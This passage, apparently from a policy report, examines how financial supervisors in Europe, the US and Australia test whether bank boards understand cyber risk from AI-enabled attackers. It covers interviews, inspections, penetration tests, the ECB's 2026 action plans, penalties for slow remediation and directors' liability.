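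An interview is the most direct way to test understanding because the supervisor can ask follow-up questions. If a director says that the bank fixes critical flaws within ten days, the supervisor might ask which flaws that figure leaves out, what would happen if the limit fell to three days, and what the board decided the last time managers missed the limit. A director who has learned only the headline figure probably won't be able to answer.

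Interviews also favour fluent speakers. Banks can coach directors, and someone who speaks confidently about "zero trust" may understand less than a hesitant colleague who is answering in a second language. The supervisor also has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and an interviewer with a list of questions but little technical knowledge may be no better able to do that than the director.

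Supervisors can read board papers to see what information directors received, and minutes to see how they used it. The regulators who investigated TSB established from such records that the board had not challenged incomplete statements of readiness. Supervisors can use the same method before anything fails, for example by comparing the flaws that are overdue for fixing in the security team's records with those in the board's summary.

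Board minutes can overstate how much directors challenged management. Companies write them knowing that a regulator may read them, and a company secretary can record that "the board challenged management on patching" after one polite question. Minutes can also understate challenge. If a committee chair tells managers a week before the meeting that their proposal is weak, and they return with a better one, the minutes may show only a unanimous vote. Drafts and emails would give a more accurate picture, but supervisors cannot read everything.

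Supervisors can observe a board directly rather than rely only on the written record. The Dutch central bank has employed organisational psychologists since the years after the financial crisis, and its supervisors sit in on some board meetings, usually after reading documents and interviewing or surveying directors. To see how the group reaches decisions, they note who speaks, whether the chief executive dominates, how the others react to an objection, and whether a question ever changes the outcome. ECB teams have also observed board meetings, including during a 2015 review of bank governance.

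Observing a board meeting can reveal problems that a single interview would miss, such as eleven directors who each understand the basics but fall silent when the technology expert speaks. But directors know the supervisor is there, so they may prepare more carefully and ask more questions than usual. Understanding is still harder to fake than engagement, because an informed question has to fit the answer that came before it. A single meeting may also include no decision about cyber risk, so observers would have to choose the right meeting or come back for another.

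### On-site inspections and outside reviewers

An on-site inspection tests whether the bank's reports are true. Inspectors spend weeks examining systems, sampling records and interviewing staff, then write findings that the bank must answer. They look mainly at the bank's controls, but can trace a problem with these up to the board. For example, they might pick an unpatched server and find out what the security team, the risk function, the audit committee and the full board each knew about it. If the server was dropped from the reports before they reached the board, the directors may have asked reasonable questions about bad information. There is more reason to doubt their oversight if the server appeared every quarter as one line in a table in the board's reports and nobody mentioned it.

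ICT is a large part of this work. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) lists strong operational resilience and ICT capabilities among its priorities. But inspections are slow and expensive, and a bank may go a long time between two on the same subject. Buch's offer to adjust some inspections may well free scarce engineers for more urgent work, but supervisors would then see less of some banks in the year when they most want to know what their boards understand.

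British regulators can use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to make a firm commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert that is often an accounting, consulting or law firm. They can also appoint the expert themselves. The regulator sets or approves the questions and the firm pays. A review of cyber governance might cover a year of board papers, interviews with every director and a comparison of what managers knew with what they reported.

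The skilled person can investigate in much more depth than supervisors can in a routine meeting, and can employ people who have run bank security teams. But regulators normally order such a review when they already have a concern, so most boards never go through one. A consulting firm may also hope for later work from the bank it is reviewing, which is one reason regulators want a say in the appointment. Hindsight also biases a review carried out after a failure, as TSB's directors complained.

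With all of these methods, the supervisor records weaknesses and forms a judgement, but does not certify that the board understands. Banks have complained for years that they cannot tell what a good result looks like, and the ECB is changing its guidance partly in response to such feedback. It will replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report on good practices, planned for early 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB updating supervisory guidance* (2026). A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlining supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency* adds that a revised guide to on-site inspections is due by the end of 2026.

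### Simulated attacks

A threat-led penetration test is a controlled attack on a firm's live systems. DORA requires financial firms that the authorities select, including large banks, to undergo one at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states might target the firm and how they work. A hired team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks without the knowledge of the firm's defenders. A small control group inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it if it threatens customers.

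The test has no pass mark. The bank reports what the attackers achieved and how it will fix the weaknesses they used. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank followed the test's rules. A director could easily mistake this attestation for proof that the bank is secure, but a bank that lost control of its payment system in the test can receive the same document.

Boards take part in the test at the beginning and the end. The management body approves the scope, so supervisors can ask why it included the trading platform and left out the old loan ledger. Once the results arrive, directors decide what to repair first and how much to spend on it. Suppose the testers moved around the network for nine days before anyone noticed. A board that doesn't understand this result may simply approve the repair plan, but one that does will ask why the alarms failed, whether an AI-driven attacker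 would have needed nine days, and when someone will test the repair.

The board's behaviour during an attack usually goes untested, because if the defenders notice the intruders and start calling executives, the control group normally steps in before the bank shuts down services or alerts the public. The three-year cycle is also long for this threat. A bank tested in early 2025 faced testers imitating attackers who did not have models like Mythos, and it may not have to repeat the test until 2028.

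The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test was broader and less realistic. The ECB gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks described how they would respond and recover. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out an actual recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB used the results in its annual review of each bank but did not convert them directly into capital requirements.

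Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reports that the results, published in July 2024, showed "room for improvement", starting with how banks would keep their business running after a hack. For the 81 banks that did not have to restore anything, the exercise relied mostly on written answers, which a security department can write well without the board's help. Banks also knew in January that the test would involve a core database failure, whereas a real attacker would not give them notice.

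What a board did afterwards is better evidence. By the time Buch told banks to address open findings from the stress test without delay, the results were almost two years old. A supervisor can ask the directors of a bank with an open finding why it is still open, what has changed since 2024 and who agreed to wait. They may have good reasons, such as a replacement system that arrives next spring. But they should know them without asking the head of IT. (Supervisors also have powers to force a correction, which are a separate matter from testing what the board knows.)

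### The action plans of 2026

Buch's letter of July 2026 came closest to a common test of how boards were responding to frontier AI, because all the large euro-area banks had to answer the same request by the same date, 31 October. They had 116 days to submit an action plan to their joint supervisory team. The plan had to build on the bank's existing cyber strategy and set out concrete measures, with the resources, responsibilities and completion date for each.

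An annex divided the work into six areas. The ECB wanted information on each area, but offered the specific actions only "for consideration", so banks could choose other measures. The questions in the table are examples of how a supervisor could use such a plan to find out what the directors understand. They do not come from the ECB.

| Area of the plan | Some of the actions the ECB suggested | A question for a non-executive |
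|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all ICT assets and monitor those that outsiders can reach | Which system did the bank find that it had not known about? |
| Patching | Prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches | What did the board postpone to free the engineers? |
| Monitoring | Watch application logs, access logs and network traffic more closely | How long could an intruder go unnoticed on a Sunday? |
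| Governance, funding and suppliers | Review budgets, risk limits, training and suppliers' readiness | Which limit did the board change, and why to that number? |
| Layered defences and old systems | Divide the network and assume that attackers will get past the outer defences | Which old system worries you most, and what surrounds it? |
| Response and recovery | Rehearse fast attacks, unknown flaws and the loss of a cloud supplier | What did the last exercise show that the board had got wrong? |

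Buch's letter did not require the management body to approve the plan, so a security department and a consulting firm could have written an excellent one that most non-executives had barely read. The plan on its own is therefore better evidence of what the bank's specialists understand than of what its board does.

Directors can take part in the discussion with the JST. A bank might, for example, have promised to cut its time limit for repairing critical flaws from 30 days to ten by March 2027. A director who took part in that decision should be able to say what it costs, which outages the board is prepared to accept and what happens if a supplier takes 20 days to produce a patch. If only the head of security can answer, the board may not understand what it agreed to, which the JST could not have seen from the plan.

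Supervisors can also test understanding by asking how a board has responded to events since July. GPT-6 Astra, which broke through the Zero Energy test network, came out in the middle of the drafting period, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, after the deadline. A bank that finished its plan in August may have assumed slower attackers. In January, a JST could ask the board what it has changed since October. A director could give a good answer by saying that nothing has changed because the plan already assumed intruders would get in, and showing where the plan assumes this. Waiting for the ECB's reply would be a poor reason for having changed nothing.

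The ECB is also comparing the plans with one another, which it calls a horizontal analysis. This should make outliers easy to find. If most banks of a similar size plan to repair internet-facing systems within five days and one plans to take 30, its JST can ask why. Without the comparison, the JST might not know that 30 days is unusual. The bank may have a good reason, such as strong barriers around those systems.

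Comparing banks' plans cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Banks use many of the same consultants and had the same annex, so some plans are probably alike for reasons that have little to do with the banks' own thinking. The plans could plausibly all be weak on suppliers, which played a part in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). If every plan contains the same vague paragraph about asking suppliers how prepared they are, comparing the plans will not expose that weakness.

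The ECB also has less fresh data to check the plans against, because it postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire to February 2027. Banks therefore submitted their plans before their questionnaire answers. Once they return the questionnaire, supervisors will be able to see whether a bank that promised faster patching had a realistic starting point.

The ECB had published no results by early December. It said in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, that it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. Buch repeated this in a speech in Paris on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. It is too early to know how many plans the ECB considers adequate, or whether it will comment on boards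 at all.

### How American supervisors approach it

The ECB's request also went to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) described the request as a preview of what American regulators might eventually demand. So far, American supervisors have taken a different approach.

Supervisors generally do not vet bank directors before appointment, except at troubled banks and in a few other cases. They judge the board mainly through examinations, where they have long rated a bank's management, including its directors, alongside its capital and other financial strengths. Someone who knows nothing about technology can therefore join a board without a supervisor asking about it, but examiners may raise the subject later if they find the board is not overseeing technology risk.

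In the autumn of 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, a term that covers everything American law previously called artificial intelligence. A board paper about "SI risk" may therefore be about an ordinary customer service chatbot.

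The framework has 16 components, including governance and accountability, cyber security, testing, internal audit and reporting. It covers AI that the bank itself uses, and examiners adapt it to the bank's size, complexity and risks. The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, but they should account for what it adds to their operational, compliance and credit risks. The ECB's position is similar on this point, because Buch asked banks to update the limits in their existing risk appetite frameworks rather than create new ones.

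Examiners may classify an AI system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners could test directors who are not specialists by asking which of the bank's agents can do the most damage. A director who names the most advanced agent instead of the one that can move money has probably misunderstood the risk.

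The OCC calls the framework a living document that will change with the technology. That keeps it current but makes it harder for a board to know what examiners will look for next year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, asked on 3 December for comments on overhauling its IT examinations to deal with AI agents, quantum computing and outside suppliers, Data Governance Signal reports.

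Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve is the most prominent advocate of adjusting such examinations to a bank's size. She has long argued that supervisors burden small banks with expectations designed for large ones. Under her leadership, the Federal Reserve told its examiners in 2025 to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on lapses in procedure or documentation that do not threaten a bank's soundness.

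A simple calculation supports part of her argument. Suppose preparing evidence for an examination takes 300 hours. That would be negligible for a bank with 40,000 employees, but a bank with 40 employees, each working 1,700 hours a year, would lose about 0.4% of its total working time. Much of that work would fall to the one person who also installs the patches. If examiners read fewer documents, they might also have more time to talk to directors, which would make the examination a better test of understanding.

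The objection to light examinations of small banks is that many of these banks depend on the same few suppliers, so examining 300 of them lightly could miss the same gap 300 times. The law allows American supervisors to examine important suppliers directly, which partly deals with this problem. But examining a supplier does not show whether a small bank's directors know what they would do on the day that supplier fails. A short conversation about that would take the directors an hour and require no paperwork, so it seems compatible with Bowman's approach.

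### Understanding or paperwork?

A test is useful if boards that understand the risk pass it much more often than boards that do not. Suppose 40 boards out of 100 understand frontier AI well enough for their decisions. A review of documents might pass 95% of those 40 and also 80% of the other 60, because consultants and security staff can produce good papers for either group. Then 38 boards that understand and 48 that do not would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that a board understands from 40% to only 44%.

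Suppose 40 of 100 boards understand frontier AI, and supervisors interview directors without giving them the questions in advance. Some good directors do badly, so 80% of the boards that understand pass, but only 30% of the others pass. Of the 50 boards that pass, 32 understand, so a pass raises the chance that a board understands from 40% to 64%. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds for any similar figures. Documents that almost every bank can produce reveal little about the board, even when they are accurate and complete.

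The same reasoning applies to weaknesses that almost every bank has. Walker reported that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92% of banks, so supervisors cannot tell from the presence of a weakness which boards understand the risk. The seriousness of the weakness and the board's response to it are more informative. In the previous year's review, *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), the ECB had already told banks to step up the repair of known cyber weaknesses and had returned to long-standing deficiencies in their risk reporting. Even board members who know the subject well may not understand their bank's exposure if they receive poor risk reports.

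By this standard, the fit and proper assessment, the time declarations and the written part of the stress test mostly measure paperwork. They are still worth having because they can exclude the worst cases with little effort, such as a board with no technical knowledge or a director with only ten days a year to spare. Penetration tests and inspections mainly measure the quality of the bank's defences and staff. A bank can do well in both because it has an excellent head of security whom the board has never had reason to question.

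Unscripted interviews, observed meetings and reviews of how particular decisions were made come closest to measuring understanding. They take the most time and depend heavily on the supervisor's skill. They are also the least consistent, since two supervisors may judge the same conversation differently, which matters when the result can affect someone's career. Supervisors could reduce this inconsistency by giving every board the same short case and having two people assess the discussion. For example, the board could be told that a new security flaw has been found and the supplier has not responded, then asked to choose between an outage tonight and a risk until Monday.

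The action plans will be a good starting point for finding out what boards know if the JSTs ask directors to defend the choices in them. If the JSTs mainly check that each plan covers the six areas, they will learn which banks can follow the instructions in an annex. Publishing good practices will help weaker banks improve, but it will also show every bank what a good plan looks like, so the next set of plans will probably read better. Supervisors will then have to rely even more on their conversations with directors.

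## What happens when known weaknesses are not corrected?

Once an auditor, tester or supervisor has reported a weakness, the firm can correct it, or someone with the authority to do so can accept the risk. Trouble usually comes from weaknesses that are neither corrected nor accepted. They stay on a list for years while everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with them.

### From discovery to closure

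Suppose a bank's internal auditors find in March that 60 former contractors can still log in to its loan system. In a sound process:

1. The auditors record the weakness, how serious they think it is and what they assumed about attackers when they rated it.
2. One named executive takes responsibility and agrees a date, such as the end of June. "The IT department" is not an owner, because nobody in particular has to explain a delay.
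3. The owner secures the money and staff. If the work needs two engineers whom the bank has already promised to another project, the June date means little.
4. Staff remove the accounts and fix the cause, which may be that managers never tell IT when a contract ends. Until then, they watch the accounts for unusual logins.
5. Someone who did not do the work retests it. Checking again in September would show whether new leavers have lost their access too.
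6. The bank closes the finding and keeps the evidence.

The bank might instead accept the risk because it will switch the loan system off in nine months. A proper acceptance names the person who decided, the reason, the temporary protections and an expiry date. That person must have the authority to accept the risk. A department head might accept a minor weakness, but only the board can accept one that could take the bank beyond the limits the board has set.

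### How the process fails

Deadlines slip most easily when a firm measures delay only against the most recent one. A report might show three of 60 findings as overdue when 25 have passed their original deadlines, because managers have extended the other 22. Directors can ask for both numbers, and for the reason behind any second extension.

A firm can also close a finding without checking that the weakness has been fixed. For example, managers might write a policy requiring IT to remove departing employees' accounts within a day, attach it to the record and mark the finding as closed, without anyone checking that the accounts are gone. The Reserve Bank of India found this problem at Kotak Mahindra Bank, one of the country's largest private banks. The Reserve Bank's examiners found serious IT deficiencies two years in a row, including in patching and in control of users' access. They checked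 the corrections Kotak had reported and judged them "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained".

Repeated acceptance is harder to spot because each decision may look sensible. For example, a manager accepts a risk for a year while waiting for a new system. The system is late, and the manager's successor renews the acceptance twice. The bank has then had the weakness for three years, although nobody decided that three years was tolerable. Different managers may also accept ten small risks on the same payment system without anyone considering them together. A simple safeguard is to send every second renewal to a more senior person, along with a list of the other risks accepted on that system.

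Tying managers' bonuses to how many findings they close makes the problem worse, because they will close the easy ones first and argue for low severity ratings on the rest.

### Why an old finding can become serious

Buch raised open supervisory findings before describing the action plan she wanted from each euro-area bank. She was concerned that old weaknesses may since have become serious. They are also a practical place to start, because an inspector has already described them and the bank needs no new scanner or consultant to find them.

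A severity rating depends on assumptions about attackers, which can become outdated. Suppose inspectors noted in 2023 that a bank reviewed an internal server's activity logs only once a week. They rated this as minor because they expected an intruder to need several weeks to reach anything valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break through the British government's hardest test network. Against an attacker with similar abilities, a weekly review would usually find the intruder after the damage was done, so the weakness is no longer minor even though the server hasn't changed.

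The bank therefore needs to rate its old findings again before deciding which to fix first. For each one, staff could ask whether the rating relied on attackers being slow, lacking skill or failing to combine the weakness with others. If the bank raised every rating, it would have no order of priority left. Some ratings will go down, for instance because the bank has since disconnected the affected server.

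In Australia, APRA also found in its 2025 review that firms' timetables for patching and correcting insecure settings did not always keep up with the faster threat. Managers who agreed deadlines before the threat changed can therefore meet every one and still leave the firm exposed for too long.

### How many findings stay open?

The ECB calls a weakness a "finding" and the action it requests in response a "measure". At the end of 2025 the largest euro-area banks had about 12,000 measures outstanding, or roughly 100 each, according to *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026). The measures cover every kind of risk, from lending to liquidity, and range from very low to very high severity.

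The ECB has not published how many of the outstanding measures concern ICT, but its figures allow a rough upper estimate. Its annual report for 2025 put credit risk at 42.5% of that year's new measures and internal governance second at 10.7% (ECB, 2026), so any category that includes ICT had a smaller share than governance. If the outstanding measures had the same mix, fewer than 1,300 would concern ICT, or about 12 per bank. The number could be higher if ICT measures take longer to complete, or if the ECB files some of them under governance.

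Even a dozen open measures can matter. The ECB launched 22 inspections of IT risk in 2025, each at a different bank. At that rate, a bank would have one about every five years, so an old finding may be the latest independent assessment of that part of its systems. The largest share of severe IT findings concerned the management of IT and cyber security, particularly protecting data and detecting intruders. Inspectors also often criticised how management bodies oversaw IT risk.

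Narring and colleagues report that the ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created in 2025, and that the number still open had fallen by another 600 by August 2026. This is partly because, since 2025, banks have been able to close low-severity measures themselves, without sending documents to the ECB or waiting for its approval. In October 2026 the ECB was due to start reviewing all open measures, and supervisors may stop following up findings that matter little to a bank's soundness. A further fall in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that banks had corrected more weaknesses.

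This policy is in tension with Buch's letter. Supervisors have good reason to stop following up thousands of trivial findings, since the engineers who answer the ECB's questions may also have to install urgent patches. But an ICT finding rated as low in 2023 might deserve a higher rating now, and the bank may close it without any outside check. The October review considers age and current relevance as well as severity, so supervisors could catch such cases, but a board should not rely on that. It can require an independent retest before anyone closes an ICT finding, whatever its rating, because banks remain responsible for correcting all of them.

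### How supervisors increase the pressure

Supervisors normally begin with a letter or a recommendation. Many of the ECB's measures are not legally binding, and most banks would rather comply than argue. If a bank does too little, the ECB can issue a binding decision with a deadline and attach a penalty for each day the bank is late. By law, the daily penalty can be up to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover, for at most six months. For a bank with €7.3 billion in annual turnover, or €20 million a day, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

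The ECB's experience with climate risk suggests that threatening banks with daily penalties can work. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 37 binding decisions to banks that had not dealt properly with climate and environmental risks, and 31 of them included daily penalties for missing the deadline. The ECB reports that banks complied in time in the vast majority of cases. It has since fined a few that did not, including Spain's Abanca, which paid €187,650 for being 65 days late. But much of the work these banks had to do consisted of analysis and new procedures. Replacing a 30-year-old payment system takes years, and a daily fine may encourage a bank to rush it.

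Regulators can take the stronger step of requiring extra capital. In 2022 criminals stole the data of 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. APRA raised Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million from July 2023 because of weaknesses in its information security, and said the increase would stay until the insurer had completed an agreed repair programme. Medibank kept the money but had to hold it as a cushion against losses. If shareholders expect a 10% return and the insurer earns 4% on safe investments, holding A$250 million costs about A$15 million for each year the repairs remain unfinished.

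Medibank may also have had a warning. Australia's privacy regulator sued the company in June 2024, alleging that consultants had told it in 2020 that its failure to turn on multifactor authentication for users was a critical weakness. According to the regulator, an intruder got in two years later with a stolen username and password because the remote-access system did not require a second check. Medibank said it would defend the case. If the allegation is right, the company left a known weakness uncorrected for longer than many banks would now allow for a dozen rounds of patching.

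Supervisors can also restrict a firm's business. From April 2024 until February 2025, the Reserve Bank of India barred Kotak from signing up new customers online and issuing new credit cards. Such a ban is probably the hardest measure for a board to ignore, since it stops growth at once. It can also limit the load on weak systems, because the bank takes on fewer customers. After repeated outages in 2023, Singapore's central bank barred DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months so that staff could concentrate on repairs.

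### Fines for slow correction

In October 2020, American regulators ordered Citigroup to correct long-standing weaknesses in its risk management, data and internal controls, and the OCC fined its main bank $400 million. In July 2024, they imposed another $135.6 million in fines because it had made too little progress, with $60.6 million from the Federal Reserve and $75 million from the OCC. The Federal Reserve criticised Citigroup for poor progress on data quality and for failing to put temporary controls in place. The OCC required a plan to ensure the bank devoted enough resources to the work.

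The case was mainly about data rather than hackers, but the two criticisms apply equally to an old computer system. A firm that needs four years to replace such a system still has to limit the danger during those years, and the board has to fund both the replacement and the interim protection.

The $135.6 million fine was small for Citigroup, which earned about $12.7 billion in 2024, or about that much every four days. The repair programme cost far more. A fine this size is unlikely to make a board choose repair over delay on financial grounds alone, though the publicity and the threat of limits on the bank's business may.

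In March 2025 ASIC sued FIIG Securities, a much smaller firm that brokers bonds in Australia, over more than four years of inadequate cyber security. According to ASIC, FIIG failed to patch its software properly, monitor its firewalls or provide enough money and staff. Intruders entered in May 2023 and took about 385 gigabytes of data. The Australian Signals Directorate alerted FIIG on 2 June, but ASIC alleged that the firm did not begin to investigate until 8 June. FIIG later notified some 18,000 clients that their information might be affected. In February 2026 the Federal Court ordered FIIG to pay a A$2.5 million penalty and A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs.

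AI was not the deciding factor in any of these cases. By early December 2026, no financial supervisor appeared to have publicly penalised a firm for failing to fix a weakness that AI-enabled attackers then used. The lack of penalties is only weak evidence that supervisors will be lenient, because cases take so long. FIIG's penalty came 33 months after the break-in. At the same pace, a firm breached in October 2026 would be penalised in July 2029.

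The first cases will probably resemble earlier ones. A court could rule that a firm should have patched a flaw without deciding how an AI model found it. AI could matter more when the court considers what was reasonable at the time, and a firm that kept its 30-day patching limit throughout 2026 would have to explain why it had ignored its supervisor's letter.

### Action against individuals

Shareholders bear most of the burden of a fine on a firm, although they did not postpone the repairs. Some supervisors can therefore act against the people in charge, as British regulators did when they fined TSB's former chief information officer. The ECB cannot itself fine a director, but it can remove one who no longer meets the requirements for the job, and it can ask a national authority to open proceedings.

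Boards can also cut pay. DBS reduced its chief executive's variable pay for 2023 by 30% after the bank's outages. Cutting pay is quicker than legal action and requires less proof, and the board can link the cut to something specific, such as an overdue finding. Pay cuts work less well on non-executives, who normally receive a fixed fee.

### When shareholders sue directors

Shareholders can also sue American directors on the company's behalf. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have shaped the rules for these suits.

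The duty to maintain oversight takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. Under later decisions, directors breach the duty if they fail entirely to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. In both cases shareholders must show not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

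Such claims nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several warnings about contamination. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on food safety, and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

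Marriott's shareholders tried to apply this reasoning to cyber security. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 without knowing that hackers were already inside its reservation system. The hackers had access to the records of up to 500 million guests before Marriott discovered the breach in 2018. Shareholders argued that the directors had known Starwood's security was poor. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2021 because the board had received regular reports on cyber risk and managers had told it that they were dealing with the weaknesses. The response may have been flawed, but the directors had not deliberately ignored the problem.

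Hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders sued the directors, pointing out that one of the company's passwords had been "solarwinds123". A board committee had heard a briefing on cyber security in February 2019, but the full board had apparently received no report on the subject by the time the attack came to light in December 2020. In 2022 the court agreed that cyber security was mission critical for a software company and that the board's reporting system was poor. It still dismissed the claim, because a poor reporting system was not the same as none and the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith.

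The court also noted that successful oversight claims usually involve a company that broke the law. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, and shareholders had not identified any law that its directors let it break. The judge left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to oversee a pure business risk.

A bank's directors could find both defences harder to use. Financial firms have legal duties to manage cyber risk, so an uncorrected weakness may itself be a breach. A supervisory finding also gives the board a dated, written warning. If directors received the same finding for three years, approved each extension without discussion and never asked for a temporary control, shareholders could argue that the directors had consciously ignored it. The shareholders might still lose if the directors had asked a few questions and believed managers' promises, because the board would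 then resemble Marriott's. The rule covers only companies incorporated in Delaware, so it would not apply to a bank in Frankfurt or Sydney.

### Does personal liability help?

Supporters of personal liability argue that directors control their own attention, which fines on the firm barely affect. A director who spends 28 days a year on a bank must choose among many subjects, and will probably spend more time on one that could end their career. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms about the senior managers regime in 2020, about 95% said it had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and few would have wanted to report that the regime had made no difference.

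Critics reply that frightened directors protect themselves first. They may ask for longer papers, pay consultants for reassuring opinions and have their questions recorded even if they don't care about the answers. Employees may also stop writing down bad news. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023, it quoted internal messages in which staff complained about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. Security staff elsewhere could still conclude that it is risky to put honest concerns in an email, which would leave boards less informed.

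The threat of personal liability may also keep good people off boards. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen found in 2021 that an Indian reform that increased directors' personal liability deterred people from serving as independent directors, especially at firms with higher litigation risk. If cyber liability has the same effect, the banks with the most open findings would have the most trouble recruiting the directors they need.

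Both sides may overestimate what directors stand to lose. Law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in 2006 that outside directors of American listed companies had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets in only 13 cases in 25 years. Insurance or the company paid in the rest. The count is old, covers one country, and leaves out lost reputations and time spent on lawsuits. Still, it suggests that candidates are responding more to fear than to the actual odds of paying, and that a rule directors understood better could deter fewer of them.

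The best case for liability is therefore limited to directors who let a serious, documented weakness run past its deadline without funding a fix, adding temporary protection or deciding to accept the risk. Those steps are within their control, whereas punishing directors because an attack succeeded would punish bad luck, since a sound firm can be breached through a flaw nobody knew about. Directors can protect themselves by correcting the weakness or openly accepting the risk, and either choice creates a record the firm needs anyway.

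A rule under which directors could be liable only for weaknesses they knew about would give them a reason not to look for any. In the EU, DORA partly addresses this by requiring firms to test their systems and audit their ICT. Directors might also accept risks too readily, signing off on weaknesses instead of having them fixed. A supervisor would then have to judge whether the reason for accepting a risk was good enough, and whether it still held when the bank renewed the acceptance.

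## Does expertise on the board make firms safer?

Supervisors want directors to understand cyber risk because they expect informed boards to make better decisions, and interviews with directors offer some support for this. The evidence that an expert on the board prevents attacks is much weaker, and some studies have found more reported breaches at firms whose leaders know about technology.

### Counting the experts

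Estimates of how many boards have cyber expertise depend heavily on how researchers measure it. EY (2024) found that 71% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned cyber security in at least one director's biography in 2024, up from 34% in 2018. But Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, checked the filings of 1,000 randomly chosen American listed companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cyber expertise, though all disclosed a financial expert.

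Company size can hardly explain the whole gap, because Lowry and colleagues also cite a figure of only 12% for the S&P 500, which includes most of the Fortune 100. A biography may mention cyber security just because the director once sat on a committee that discussed it.

Very few directors count as experts under stricter measures. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) cites a study of 239 directors who sat on cyber security committees at 62 firms. One had formal education in the subject, five had training or certificates, and 16 had practical experience. At most 22 directors, or 9%, fell into any of these groups. For AI, Business Chief (2026) reports a Conference Board finding that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI a material risk, while 2.7% of their directors had disclosed expertise in it.

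Surveys mostly measure directors' attention or confidence, which may have little to do with what they know:

- In a survey of 577 American directors that Lowry and colleagues cite, cyber security came last of 19 responsibilities when directors rated how effective their boards were.
- In Britain's latest breaches survey, 72% of businesses called cyber security a high priority for senior management, about the same as a year earlier, techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports.
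- Cyber security was among Australian directors' top five concerns four years ago but has since dropped out, according to Garaca Djurdjevic (2026), in *How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness*.

Garaca Djurdjevic also reports a survey by the law firm MinterEllison of 150 senior decision-makers in Australia. It found that 95% of their organisations had a formal framework for governing AI and 71% had suffered a cyber incident in the past year. With frameworks this common, having one does little to distinguish safer organisations from the rest.

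### What experts do differently

Lowry and colleagues interviewed 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for cyber security and seven consultants. Five of the directors counted as experts because they described themselves that way and had been directly responsible for managing cyber security.

Boards with and without experts did much the same things. They received reports from the head of security, asked questions and took training. But most of the security specialists said that boards without experts often asked superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or asked about whatever attack had just been in the news. One consultant said that real understanding shows in a director's follow-up questions. Some boards also relied on the head of security to teach them both the subject and how to oversee it, which let the head of security decide how their own work would be reviewed.

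CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025) describes a survey by the same researchers of another 33 heads of security. Their median estimate was that 40% of their peers filter board reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. This is their impression of other people's behaviour, so the true share could be quite different. Still, only one of the 33 answered zero, while the non-expert directors generally did not see filtering as a problem.

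The interviews describe how expertise could help, but the researchers did not measure breaches, so they cannot show that expertise reduces them. Security specialists also have an obvious reason to value security expertise. Proudfoot and Madnick recommend nearly the opposite in a Harvard Business Review article based on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives. They advise boards to concentrate on choosing and overseeing good security executives, and call recruiting more expert directors the wrong use of time and effort.

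### Expertise and reported breaches

*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) found that firms whose chief executives had IT expertise suffered fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017.

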